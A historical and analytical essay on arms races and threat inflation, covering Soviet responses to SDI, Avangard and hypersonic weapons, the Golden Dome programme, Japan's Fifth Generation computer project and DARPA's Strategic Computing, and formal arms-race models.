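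The two main decisions of 1984 had other causes. One reorganised Skif, a project begun in 1976 to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit. Skif had produced no hardware, and the government probably acted because the giant Energiya rocket that would carry the laser was nearly ready. Podvig thinks Reagan's initiative may have made lobbying for such projects easier, but he found no document linking the two. The other decision, made two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon, started Kontakt, a rocket that a MiG-31 fighter would launch at satellites. The Soviets were clearly copying the Americans with Kontakt, but the weapon they copied had no connection with SDI.

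Shortly after the speech, the Military Industrial Commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The American physicists, who had much better access to the American work, reached a similar judgement four years later.

### The symmetric response

Despite Velikhov's reassuring finding, the Soviet defence industry had seen an opportunity, and its internal reports called for more research on beam weapons whatever their prospects. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved a large research package that the industry had prepared. The package was meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own layered defence, but it included no commitment to deploy one.

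The package had two parts, each under a different ministry. D-20 covered ground-based defences. It centred on the A-135 system around Moscow, which the government had first approved in 1978, and included short-range weapons to protect missile silos. One of these, Sambo, would have destroyed incoming warheads with metal rods. SK-1000 covered space. It included studies of weapons that could strike the earth from orbit, new projects for space mines and an anti-satellite interceptor launched from existing missiles, and Skif. The ministry in charge also added almost every Soviet launcher and satellite project then under way, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks it did so to get more reliable funding.

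This was nominally a symmetric response on the scale of the American programme, but much of it was existing work, relabelled. The new projects are better evidence that Reagan's speech had sped up development, but most existed only as studies, and the space mines had no flight test planned before 1992.

The leadership also had reasons other than SDI to agree. Washington was openly debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement limiting strategic weapons, and Moscow believed arms control was collapsing. Some Soviet political and military leaders feared missile defences would be destabilising, but they had no alternative plan to propose. The American promise helped one side of a Soviet argument, as Glaser's account of hardliners would predict.

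### The laser that never reached orbit

Skif shows how the programme grew and then collapsed. In 1985 the government told the builders to fly a spacecraft the following year, even if it was little more than a dummy. The industry wanted to prove it could build complex systems in space. By autumn 1986 the craft, called Skif-DM, carried a radar, a low-power laser for aiming, and targets to release and track.

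In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in Iceland. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would limit SDI, and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused. Because tests in space had been a central issue, a Soviet laser platform was now an embarrassment. In February 1987 the commission in charge of the platform's flight cancelled the targets, the tracking and an experiment that would have imitated a working laser. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment.

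Energiya flew well on 15 May 1987, but a software error in Skif-DM's guidance system kept the craft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared the Soviet Union a serious diplomatic setback. By September all work on the next version had stopped. Work on the beam weapons in SK-1000 seems to have ended that year too.

### Cheaper ways to beat a shield

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the military and industry for ways to defeat an American missile defence instead of copying it. This led to two programmes of asymmetric response, which the government approved in the summer of 1987.

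The first, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would have made missiles harder to stop. An interceptor in space has its best chance during the first few minutes of flight, while the rocket is burning and gives off a lot of heat. Soviet engineers proposed engines that burned out sooner, heat-absorbing coatings, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not stay on one spot. They also studied a version of their largest missile with eight separate second stages, which would have split one target into eight while the defence was still trying to hit it. Decoys and manoeuvring warheads would have made interception harder later in the flight.

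The second programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would have attacked the American satellites directly, using weapons launched from the ground and aircraft. The Soviets estimated that it would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. Most projects in the two programmes used proven technology. SDI had already failed Nitze's test, because the Soviets could defeat it for far less than it would cost to build.

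The Soviets did not carry out most of the countermeasures. Officials had designed them as insurance, in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Podvig argues that this insurance gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts in weapons without first settling the dispute over missile defence. At the Washington summit of December 1987, Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles and effectively stopped pressing the issue of SDI.

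The dates do not fit this argument perfectly, because Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI at the end of February 1987, some months before the Defence Council considered the countermeasures. But officials were already studying possible outcomes that winter. A January 1987 memorandum in Kataev's papers analysed four, including one in which the United States left every treaty after both sides had halved their forces. Gorbachev was also hearing the same advice from outside the government. Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, told a Moscow forum that February that SDI was a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that Germany went round in 1940.

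### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

Many American conservatives believe that SDI hastened the Soviet collapse. In *Victory*, a 1994 book that Podvig cites, Peter Schweizer credits a deliberate Reagan strategy. On this view, SDI moved the competition into a field where the United States had the advantage. Soviet leaders saw that their economy could not keep up, so they made concessions and eventually lost. Reykjavik is the best evidence for this reading, because Gorbachev offered far more than any earlier Soviet leader and asked mainly for limits on SDI in return. Soviet officials have also admitted that the programme seriously worried them.

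If SDI persuaded Moscow to stop competing, then a promise of decisive advantage worked as the deterrence model says it can. Kataev's papers mostly contradict that view. SDI's supporters credit it with bringing the Soviets back to the arms talks they had left in 1983, but Soviet positions barely changed between then and the resumption, and internal estimates did not cover SDI specifically until about 1985. Podvig found no sign that Moscow ever thought of trading its missiles for limits on SDI. Soviet leaders were prepared to postpone cuts and wait for the Americans to reconsider. He concludes that SDI obstructed agreements those leaders already wanted.

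The argument that SDI strained the Soviet economy is also weak. The expensive Soviet projects, such as the Moscow defences and the Energiya rocket, predated Reagan's speech, and the ones that followed it were cheap or never got past the design stage. Moving resources to civilian use did not become prominent in the records until about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat quoted in a draft of Podvig (2013), wrote that SDI "never got off the ground" as a way to strain the Soviet economy.

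Podvig's evidence has limits. He warns that figures for Soviet military spending are very unreliable, so he judges the size of the effort by tests and hardware. Kataev worked on the defence industry, and his papers cover weapons more fully than Gorbachev's reasons for wanting reform. SDI may have deepened Gorbachev's sense that his country was falling behind in technology without leaving much trace in files about missiles, but showing this would require other documents. The claim that an arms race over SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union does not fit the documents Podvig uses.

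The programme did not dissuade the Soviets from investing in large missiles either, and it gave their designers a new argument for improving them.

### From Albatros to Avangard

One such improvement was Albatros, a proposed missile carrying a glider. The Soviet government approved the project in February 1987. An ordinary warhead coasts through space on a predictable arc, but the glider would separate from the missile and fly most of the way inside the atmosphere, where it would be harder to detect and hit. The official reason for the project was to defeat SDI. Podvig adds that its developer, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, was the only Soviet missile design bureau without a new ICBM in development, and Albatros was its way to get one.

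The government cancelled the missile in 1989 but kept the glider, which flew twice in 1990. The Soviet collapse interrupted the tests, and the project might well have lapsed without a new American missile defence.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which he said prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states" such as North Korea. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia gave up START II, which it had tied to the survival of the ABM Treaty. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, so Russia could now keep its heavy missiles, the cheapest way to overwhelm a defence.

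The United States began placing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. In February that year Russia flew the Albatros glider again, and this time officials presented it as a response to the new American defences.

Putin unveiled the project, now called Avangard, on 1 March 2018 in his annual address to parliament. He presented it with several other weapons, including a heavy ICBM, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and showed animations of them evading American defences. He called Avangard "absolutely invulnerable to any air or missile defence system". Russia had objected for years to the American withdrawal from the treaty, he said, but "nobody wanted to listen to us. So listen now." The speech also had a domestic audience, as Russia's presidential election was seventeen days away.

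Putin's account of Avangard as a reply to the American withdrawal is partly true. The design dated from 1987 and was meant to counter a system that was never built, but the project survived and received more money after 2002. Avangard entered service in December 2019. Russia's need for it is more doubtful. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors, while Russia had around 1,500 warheads deployed on missiles and bombers and could overwhelm the defence without a glider. Russian planners were guarding against what the Americans might build later, much as McNamara in 1961 had guarded against what Soviet factories might produce.

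### The hypersonic gap

Avangard is a hypersonic weapon, meaning that it flies at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvres on the way. Within weeks of Putin's speech, American officials were talking about a gap. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's new head of research, said that hypersonic weapons were his first priority. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that the country had no defence against them and relied on the threat of retaliation, as it already did against ordinary Russian ICBMs.

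Funding for hypersonic weapons followed. In April 2018 the Air Force gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $928 million for a hypersonic missile. The Pentagon's annual request for hypersonic research rose from $2.6 billion for 2020 to $6.9 billion for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Putin's speech is only part of the explanation. The Air Force could hardly have arranged such a contract in seven weeks, so the plan must have existed before he spoke. The Pentagon had been testing gliders since 2010, and China was at least as large a concern as Russia. Two weeks before Putin's speech, Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had told Congress that the United States was falling behind China on hypersonic weapons. In October 2021, after reports that China had sent a glider most of the way round the world, General Mark Milley, the most senior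 American military officer, called the test very close to a "Sputnik moment".

The word "gap" is misleading because the countries were building gliders for different purposes. Avangard carries a nuclear warhead to targets that Russia could already hit. The American weapons are meant to destroy defended targets in a regional war with conventional explosives, which requires far greater accuracy. The number of gliders each country has deployed is therefore a poor measure of its strength. In 2020 the physicists Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated that gliders lose so much speed to drag that a ballistic missile on a low path could reach the same target sooner. They also found that American satellites could track a glider by its heat. Even so, manoeuvring missiles could threaten American aircraft carriers and bases near China.

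By the end of 2024 the United States had not put a hypersonic missile into service, and the Air Force had cancelled the one it ordered in April 2018.

### The Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office, President Trump ordered the Defense Department to build a shield against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, including weapons based in space. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) recounts that he soon renamed it from Iron Dome, the name of a more limited Israeli system, to Golden Dome. In the order, he recalled Reagan's programme and regretted its cancellation. Earlier administrations had designed national defences to stop small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and relied on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump's order also covered attacks by "peer" powers, meaning Russia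 and China.

In May 2025 Trump promised to finish the job Reagan had started, "forever ending the missile threat to the American homeland". PBS (2026) reports that he expected the shield to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029. This went further than Reagan, who had offered a research goal with no date.

The estimated costs differ widely, partly because the Pentagon keeps most of the design secret.

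| Source of estimate | Date | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole system, finished in three years |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | May 2025 | $161 billion to $542 billion | Space-based interceptors only, over 20 years |
| Pentagon | 2026 | $185 billion | The first ten years |
| CBO | May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A system matching the order, over 20 years |

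The CBO, which estimates costs for Congress, had to invent a design that would meet the order. It estimated that about 60 per cent of the total would go on interceptors in space. These must hit a missile during the three to five minutes when its engines burn, so they have to orbit low, at 300 to 500 kilometres. Satellites at that height move constantly relative to the ground, and most would be out of range when a missile was launched. Drag from the thin air would also limit each one to about five years in orbit. To engage just ten ICBMs launched almost together, the CBO estimated that the United States would need 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, and nearly 1,600 replacements every year.

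The first set alone would therefore cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each missile it could engage. If a rival could launch ten more missiles at the same moment from the same region, the United States would have to roughly double the constellation. An ICBM costs far less than $17 billion, so this design would fail Nitze's test much as SDI did.

The CBO found that the whole system could deal with an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Rivals worry that the shield could stop the missiles they have left after an American first strike. The CBO called the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on what adversaries believe about the shield and how they respond. The programme's head,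 General Michael Guetlein, says that outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about a largely classified design. He hopes that directed-energy weapons and AI will lower the cost of each interception. The independent analyst Todd Harrison estimates the system's cost at $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on how many interceptors go into space.

Trump's promise quickly attracted money, as Reagan's had. Congress gave the Golden Dome about $25 billion for the 2026 financial year, and the Space Force has since awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to twelve companies for work on space-based interceptors. For 2027 the administration asked for about $17.5 billion, but put only $398 million of it in the ordinary defence budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty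 Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without the additional money.

In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the Golden Dome request in its draft bill and said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee's *Defense, 2027* allots $9.4 billion to Golden Dome work through the ordinary budget. The senators objected to the way the administration sought the money but did not reject the shield. Even the full amount would fall far short of what the CBO's design requires, and the first test of an interceptor in space is due only in 2028, close to the date by which Trump promised a finished system.

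### What China and Russia have done

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing". The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States. That October, Russia announced long test runs of its nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone, both meant to go around or under a missile shield. Putin had unveiled both in 2018, so they were not developed in response to the Golden Dome, though it gave him a new reason to publicise them. In 2026 a Russian foreign ministry official said that the Golden Dome would soon put weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026).

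China's largest reply to American missile defence may have begun before Trump's order. In 2021 independent analysts found about 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs of the country's northern and western deserts. A bigger force is the obvious way for a country with few warheads to be sure that some would get through. But China has not explained the build-up, and it could equally want more missiles for a crisis over Taiwan or for the status of a leading nuclear power.

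On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States had weapons in orbit that could defend its forces, but he did not identify them. AsiaOne's *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop its military build-up in space. The week before, the state news agency Xinhua had warned that American weapons in space could create a "security dilemma".

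Six weeks after Meink's statement, China tried to shoot down a missile with a projectile fired from a satellite. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the test, who did not say whether the projectile hit. It was the first publicly known attempt of its kind by any country, and the Golden Dome depends on the same technique. Such a weapon could also attack satellites, including those an American shield would need, so it may be both a symmetric and an asymmetric response.

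The test is poor evidence that the Golden Dome announcement provoked China. The satellite, Shiyan-33, went into orbit in March 2026, fourteen months after Trump's order, and China had probably begun work on such a weapon before the order. The satellite was already in orbit when China's foreign ministry was urging the Americans to stop. Trump's order may have sped up the test or made it easier to fund, as Reagan's speech did for Soviet designers, but no Chinese document comparable to Kataev's papers is available to show this.

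American officials did not take the test as a reason for restraint. In *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), a Pentagon official said the test showed that China was developing weapons that threatened American security, and that this was exactly why Trump had created the Space Force. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States tested weapons in space too and was well ahead of China and Russia.

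## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American response, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Japan was an American ally and the project was civilian, but Americans who wanted money for computer research presented it as a threat. Two years later the Pentagon had its own programme, which had cost about $1 billion by 1993. This is the only one of the historical cases in which the feared technology was AI.

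### What Japan announced

Engineers sorted computers into generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips that held a whole processor. MITI wanted the fifth generation to differ in what it could do. The machines would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and people would talk to them in plain language, the way they now talk to ChatGPT, Tokyo Weekender notes. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the budget at $500 million and says the ministry planned no commercial products. Japan had grown rich partly on imported technology, and the project's leaders wanted the country to make its own discoveries. They also wanted computers that handled Japanese better.

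One of the project's two technical bets was on logic programming. In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them instead of carrying out steps the programmer has written. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can name Carl's grandmother without instructions for finding her. Each such deduction is called an inference, and a machine with a large store of knowledge would need to make enormous numbers of them.

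The Japanese hoped to get that speed from their other bet, parallel hardware. Nearly all computers of the time had one processor that took one step at a time. The Japanese planned to link many processors that would work on different parts of a problem at once. Logic seemed to suit this, because a machine can test several rules at the same time.

Many of the Fifth Generation project's ideas came from abroad. Researchers in Marseille and London had developed the logic language Prolog, and some of the thinking about parallel machines came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The project started small. Its institute, ICOT, opened in 1982 with about forty engineers, all under 35, on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies. It held conferences, published a journal in English, and welcomed foreign visitors.

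### How the plan became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules learned from human specialists such as doctors or chemists. The Japanese planners consulted him, and he spoke at the Tokyo conference where they announced the project, praising it and calling for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about the project. AI researchers had lost much of their government funding in the 1970s, after promising more than they could deliver. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum saw the Japanese plan as a way to win back that funding.

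In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of wealth and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to build an industry on it. They predicted that if Japan succeeded, it would gain a decisive economic advantage and become the world's dominant industrial power, while the United States would end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

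They proposed an American project on the scale of the moon landings and called it "essential to the national defense". They predicted that computers would soon manage air battles and make existing guided weapons look like toys. They also thought the United States should not lose the technology to Japan, because the Japanese were casual about technical secrets. A Pentagon official had told them that his department would pay for an American Fifth Generation if they could think of a good defence application.

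Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, attacked the book in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that two leading American researchers had announced in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". He also complained that the book promised non-military reasons for a crash programme but never gave any. Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest, since he had helped found two companies that sold AI software. Both later won contracts under the Pentagon's programme.

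John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, was milder. He agreed that expert systems would become more important and that Japanese computer research overall was very competitive. After visiting ICOT, he thought its engineers would succeed in building parallel logic machines, which was straightforward engineering, but that making the machines intelligent would take scientific discoveries that could not be scheduled. He also learned that nobody was working on giving computers common sense, which was his own field.

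McCarthy disliked talk of a battle that only one country's computer industry could survive. He also thought the moon landings were the wrong model. Their managers knew the necessary steps in advance and could cut any other work. He thought this approach would be disastrous in a field where nobody knew which research would matter. He wanted the government to fund researchers' best proposals. That would have benefited researchers like him, but his forecast for ICOT proved right.

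### How DARPA used the threat

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the American programme from interviews and internal papers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned the history and later withdrew its funding. The book shows that the programme's main ideas were older than the Japanese threat. In 1979 Robert Kahn agreed to run DARPA's computing office on condition that its budget would grow. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for large advances. In the summer of 1981, before MITI's announcement, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed machine intelligence among the technologies that could greatly improve American weapons.

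Kahn took his idea to DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its plan. Cooper saw the Japanese project as what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever for attracting new money", though he did not think Japan posed a major threat.

In his first written proposal, of September 1982, Kahn warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI, and he called AI the last part of the computer field in which America still led. The spending comparison was shaky. If Garvey's figure is right, Japan planned to spend about $50 million a year. Kahn's office alone had $82 million for computing in 1982, though only part of that went to AI.

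Japan was an ally, so the Pentagon could not easily use it to justify a military programme. In Kahn's draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. DARPA published the final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), that October. Its executive summary stresses the need to "hold the field against larger forces" and does not mention Japan, though the subtitle, "New-Generation Computing Technology", echoes the Japanese project's name.

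In Congress, however, Japan was the best argument DARPA had. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable. Many computer scientists thought he was panicking, but some legislators and their staff took him seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He reminded Cooper of what Japan had done to the American car industry and recommended giving DARPA much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

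Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. They still presented Japan to Congress as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. Reagan signed the bill that funded the programme on 8 December 1983. Cooper's admission makes this a clear case of deliberate threat inflation, whereas most of the officials who raised the alarm in 1909 and 1957 believed it.

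### Was Japan the cause or the excuse?

Japan's plan had little influence on what DARPA wanted to build, because Kahn had chosen the research before he knew of it. The plan probably had a good deal of influence on how much money Congress gave him and how quickly. Strategic Computing's funding came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, and a congressional aide was urging the agency to ask for more.

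Reagan was raising defence spending anyway, so DARPA might have won an increase without Japan. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, criticises it for not reporting how much DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after the new money arrived. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much extra research the Japanese threat produced. Roland and Shiman call it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without Japan. Much of the evidence about motives comes from interviews, and Cooper may have liked to appear shrewd in hindsight, but the changing rationale in the drafts supports his account.

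The evidence that Japan caused a reaction is stronger for American industry. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the presidents of computer companies when he learned of the Japanese plan. Partly in response, William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, brought together eighteen industry leaders early in 1982. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which rival companies pooled researchers and shared the results. Companies that paid for a line of research had exclusive use of its patents for three years. Nineteen companies had joined when MCC opened in September 1983. IBM and AT&T stayed out, possibly because both had just been through long antitrust cases. In 1984 Congress reduced the damages that companies doing joint research could face under antitrust law.

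Britain and the European Community also responded. Britain set up the Alvey programme, named after the engineer whose committee proposed it, and the Community set up ESPRIT. Garvey says that the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT, but European ministers had approved a pilot phase in December 1982, ten months before DARPA published its plan. The American budget may still have made ESPRIT larger. The table takes the figures for the two American programmes from Roland and Shiman and the rest from Garvey.

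| Programme | Paid for by | Cost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan's trade ministry | $500 million | Ten years |
| MCC | American companies | $300 million | First eight years |
| Strategic Computing | The Pentagon | $1 billion | 1983 to 1993 |
| Alvey | British government and industry | $500 million | Five years |
| ESPRIT | European Community and industry | $1.5 billion | First five years |

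The four Western programmes together cost more than six times as much as the Japanese project.

### What the Pentagon ordered

Cooper thought Congress would pay for weapons more readily than for research, so he insisted that the plan include one application for each of the armed services. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help fly and fight, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. DARPA expected these demanding applications to "pull" the underlying technology forward. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

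DARPA wanted the vehicle to drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own way, scout a target and report back. Its planners thought this would take an expert system that applied 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones managed 50 to 100, and a vision system that ran at least 10 billion instructions a second, when existing machines managed 30 to 40 million. DARPA published year-by-year timetables for these advances, although many of the advances depended on breakthroughs.

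Two members of a Defense Science Board panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready. Brooks feared that the programme would waste a generation of bright young scientists on problems nobody could yet solve. He suggested that DARPA build on small, powerful computers, which were already improving quickly because of commercial demand. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists, warned that the Pentagon was paying for killer robots.

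### What the programmes achieved

DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's associate. The Navy got two expert systems that helped it plan, and the work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded its goals. DART, a program that planned military transport, was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that, according to its admirers, it repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

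The programme failed at its main goal, general-purpose AI. Researchers could build a vision system for one vehicle or an expert system for one task, but could not make either work elsewhere, and faster computers did not solve the problem. According to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020), the AI goals had disappeared by 1990. DARPA had turned to high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for scientific calculation.

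Strategic Computing's best-known product was the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors. It helped to prove that large parallel computers could work, but they were hard to program. About 90 per cent of its maker's machines went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Issues in Science and Technology still calls it misleading to describe Strategic Computing as a failure, because complex technologies can take decades to prove useful.

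MCC's best-known project, Cyc, tried to write down human common sense as a vast set of rules, a problem nobody at ICOT was working on. Cyc was far from finished when it left the consortium in the mid-1990s. The Alvey programme got British companies and universities to work together but did not save the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the Japanese companies behind ICOT, bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. The European Community renewed ESPRIT until 1998, but European computer makers did not catch up with their American and Japanese rivals.

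By 1992 ICOT had built single-processor and multiprocessor logic machines, as McCarthy had expected, but they could not hold a conversation or understand the world as MITI had hoped. ICOT had designed its hardware for logic, but ordinary microprocessors improved so fast that cheap general-purpose computers took away much of its advantage. Few companies adopted ICOT's programming languages, so demand for the machines was low. MITI ended the main project on schedule, kept a small follow-on effort and gave the software away. By then Japan's economy was in trouble. Garvey notes that American computer scientists called the Japanese project a failure without judging the Western programmes by the same standard. At a 1985 conference, one participant had declared Strategic Computing a success because "We've got the money".

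### Why no spiral followed

Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, writes that Japan's announcement set off a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. The Western programmes reacted to Japan, and perhaps to one another. But an arms race also needs the rival to respond, and there is little sign that Japan did. ICOT kept to its ten-year plan, and MITI did not turn the project into a military one. In another article, Garvey describes the project as open, international and free of military influence.

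One reason is that nobody came close to building a computer that could reason. If Japan had built one, Washington might have been frightened into spending far more, as it was by the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Instead, expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, and both countries had spent heavily on research without gaining a lead they could exploit.

American money also ran short. At the end of 1985 Congress ordered cuts in Pentagon research that cost DARPA $47.5 million. Then the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act forced automatic cuts across the government to reduce the deficit. Reagan exempted his missile defence programme, so other military research lost more. Americans still worried about Japanese competition, but not enough for Congress to protect the programme it had funded two years earlier.

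The rivalry with Japan was also commercial. A Japanese lead in computers could have taken sales and jobs from American companies, and might have made the Pentagon dependent on foreign chips, but nobody expected Japan to attack. Companies could respond by making better products. The personal computer, which DARPA's planners had largely ignored, created a market in which companies eventually spent far more on research than the $1 billion for Strategic Computing, according to Roland and Shiman. Many Republicans objected to the government taking sides in commercial competition. In April 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after he had used agency money to support an American company that was talking to Japanese investors. Fields later ran MCC.

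Finally, ICOT's openness made the threat easy to check. American analysts in the 1950s had to guess what Soviet factories were making, but anyone could read ICOT's journal or visit its offices. The threat was still exaggerated in 1983 because Cooper and Kahn, who had looked at ICOT's work, were also asking Congress for money. But ICOT's openness made the alarm hard to keep up once its published results fell short of its goals.

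## Models and experiments on whether talk changes arming

Tokyo did not respond to American alarm over Japanese computers, whereas a covering letter that reached Stalin mentioned Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement. Theorists have tried to work out when such statements matter by building models that specify what each government wants, knows and reacts to. These models cannot prove what happened in 1950, but they show which conditions must hold for a leader's claims to change what a rival builds.

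### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson supposed that a country's military spending changes each year for three reasons. It rises with the rival's spending, at a rate k. It falls with the burden of the country's own spending, at a rate a. A fixed push, g, covers the grievances and ambitions that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. So:

change in own spending = (k × rival's spending) − (a × own spending) + g

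If both countries have the same k, a and g, each country's spending settles at g / (a − k), where the change is zero. If a is 0.5 and g is 10, each country settles at 50 when k is 0.3 and at 100 when k is 0.4, so a modest increase in touchiness doubles the spending. When k reaches 0.5, the reaction to the rival cancels out the burden, and each country adds 10 every year without limit.

Alarming talk matters in this model only if it raises k or g. A speech that makes a country more ambitious or more resentful raises its g. If one country's g rises from 10 to 15 while k is 0.4 for both, that country ends up at about 128 and its rival at about 122, even though the rival's attitudes have not changed. In 1909 Grey in effect told the Commons that Germany's k was zero. If he was right, British shipbuilding could not have driven German shipbuilding, and British speeches could have done so only by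 raising Germany's g.

Exaggerated estimates act like a higher k, because governments react to what they believe the rival is spending. If k is really 0.2, each country should settle at about 33. If each believes the other is spending twice what it really is, the effective k is 0.4 and each settles at 100. In the model, spending falls back to 33 once the estimates are corrected, but American missile orders did not fall after satellites disproved the missile gap. Richardson's model leaves out contractors, voters and each country's beliefs about what its rival intends.

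### When words carry information

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström built a model around intentions in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Two governments decide at the same moment whether to buy a new weapon. If neither does, both score zero. A government that arms bears a cost that only it knows, and if it arms alone, it gains a little from being ahead. A government that holds back while its rival arms suffers a large loss. The cost of arming is partly political, so it is low for a leader who would win votes by building the weapon.

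Suppose that each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that arming when the rival does not brings a gain of 1, and that being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 120. A government that thinks its rival will arm with probability p should arm if its own cost is below 1 × (1 − p) + 120 × p. If the rival were certain to hold back, only governments with costs below 1, one in a hundred, would arm. But each government knows there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival is one of these, so arming is worthwhile at any cost up to about 2.2. Because each government expects the other to reason this way, the limit rises to 3.6, then 5.3, and after eighteen steps every government arms, even if both are peaceful and each thinks the other almost certainly is.

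The chain of reasoning can break if few governments find arming fairly cheap, because each step then brings in too few of them to alarm the rest. A race is also avoidable if everyone knows what one of the two governments really wants.

Baliga and Sjöström then let each government send a message before deciding whether to arm. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that it is free to send and not binding. They found a pattern in which talk works, even though every government wants its rival unarmed and will say whatever might achieve that. Governments with very low or high arming costs send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one. If both messages are hostile, neither government arms. If both are friendly, only a government with very low costs arms. If the messages differ, both arm.

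The in-between governments accept a higher risk of a race in return for knowing what the rival will do. They also break the chain by identifying themselves, because a government that hears a friendly message then has to fear only a rival that would arm no matter what. If such rivals are rare enough, the chance of a race drops from certainty to almost zero.

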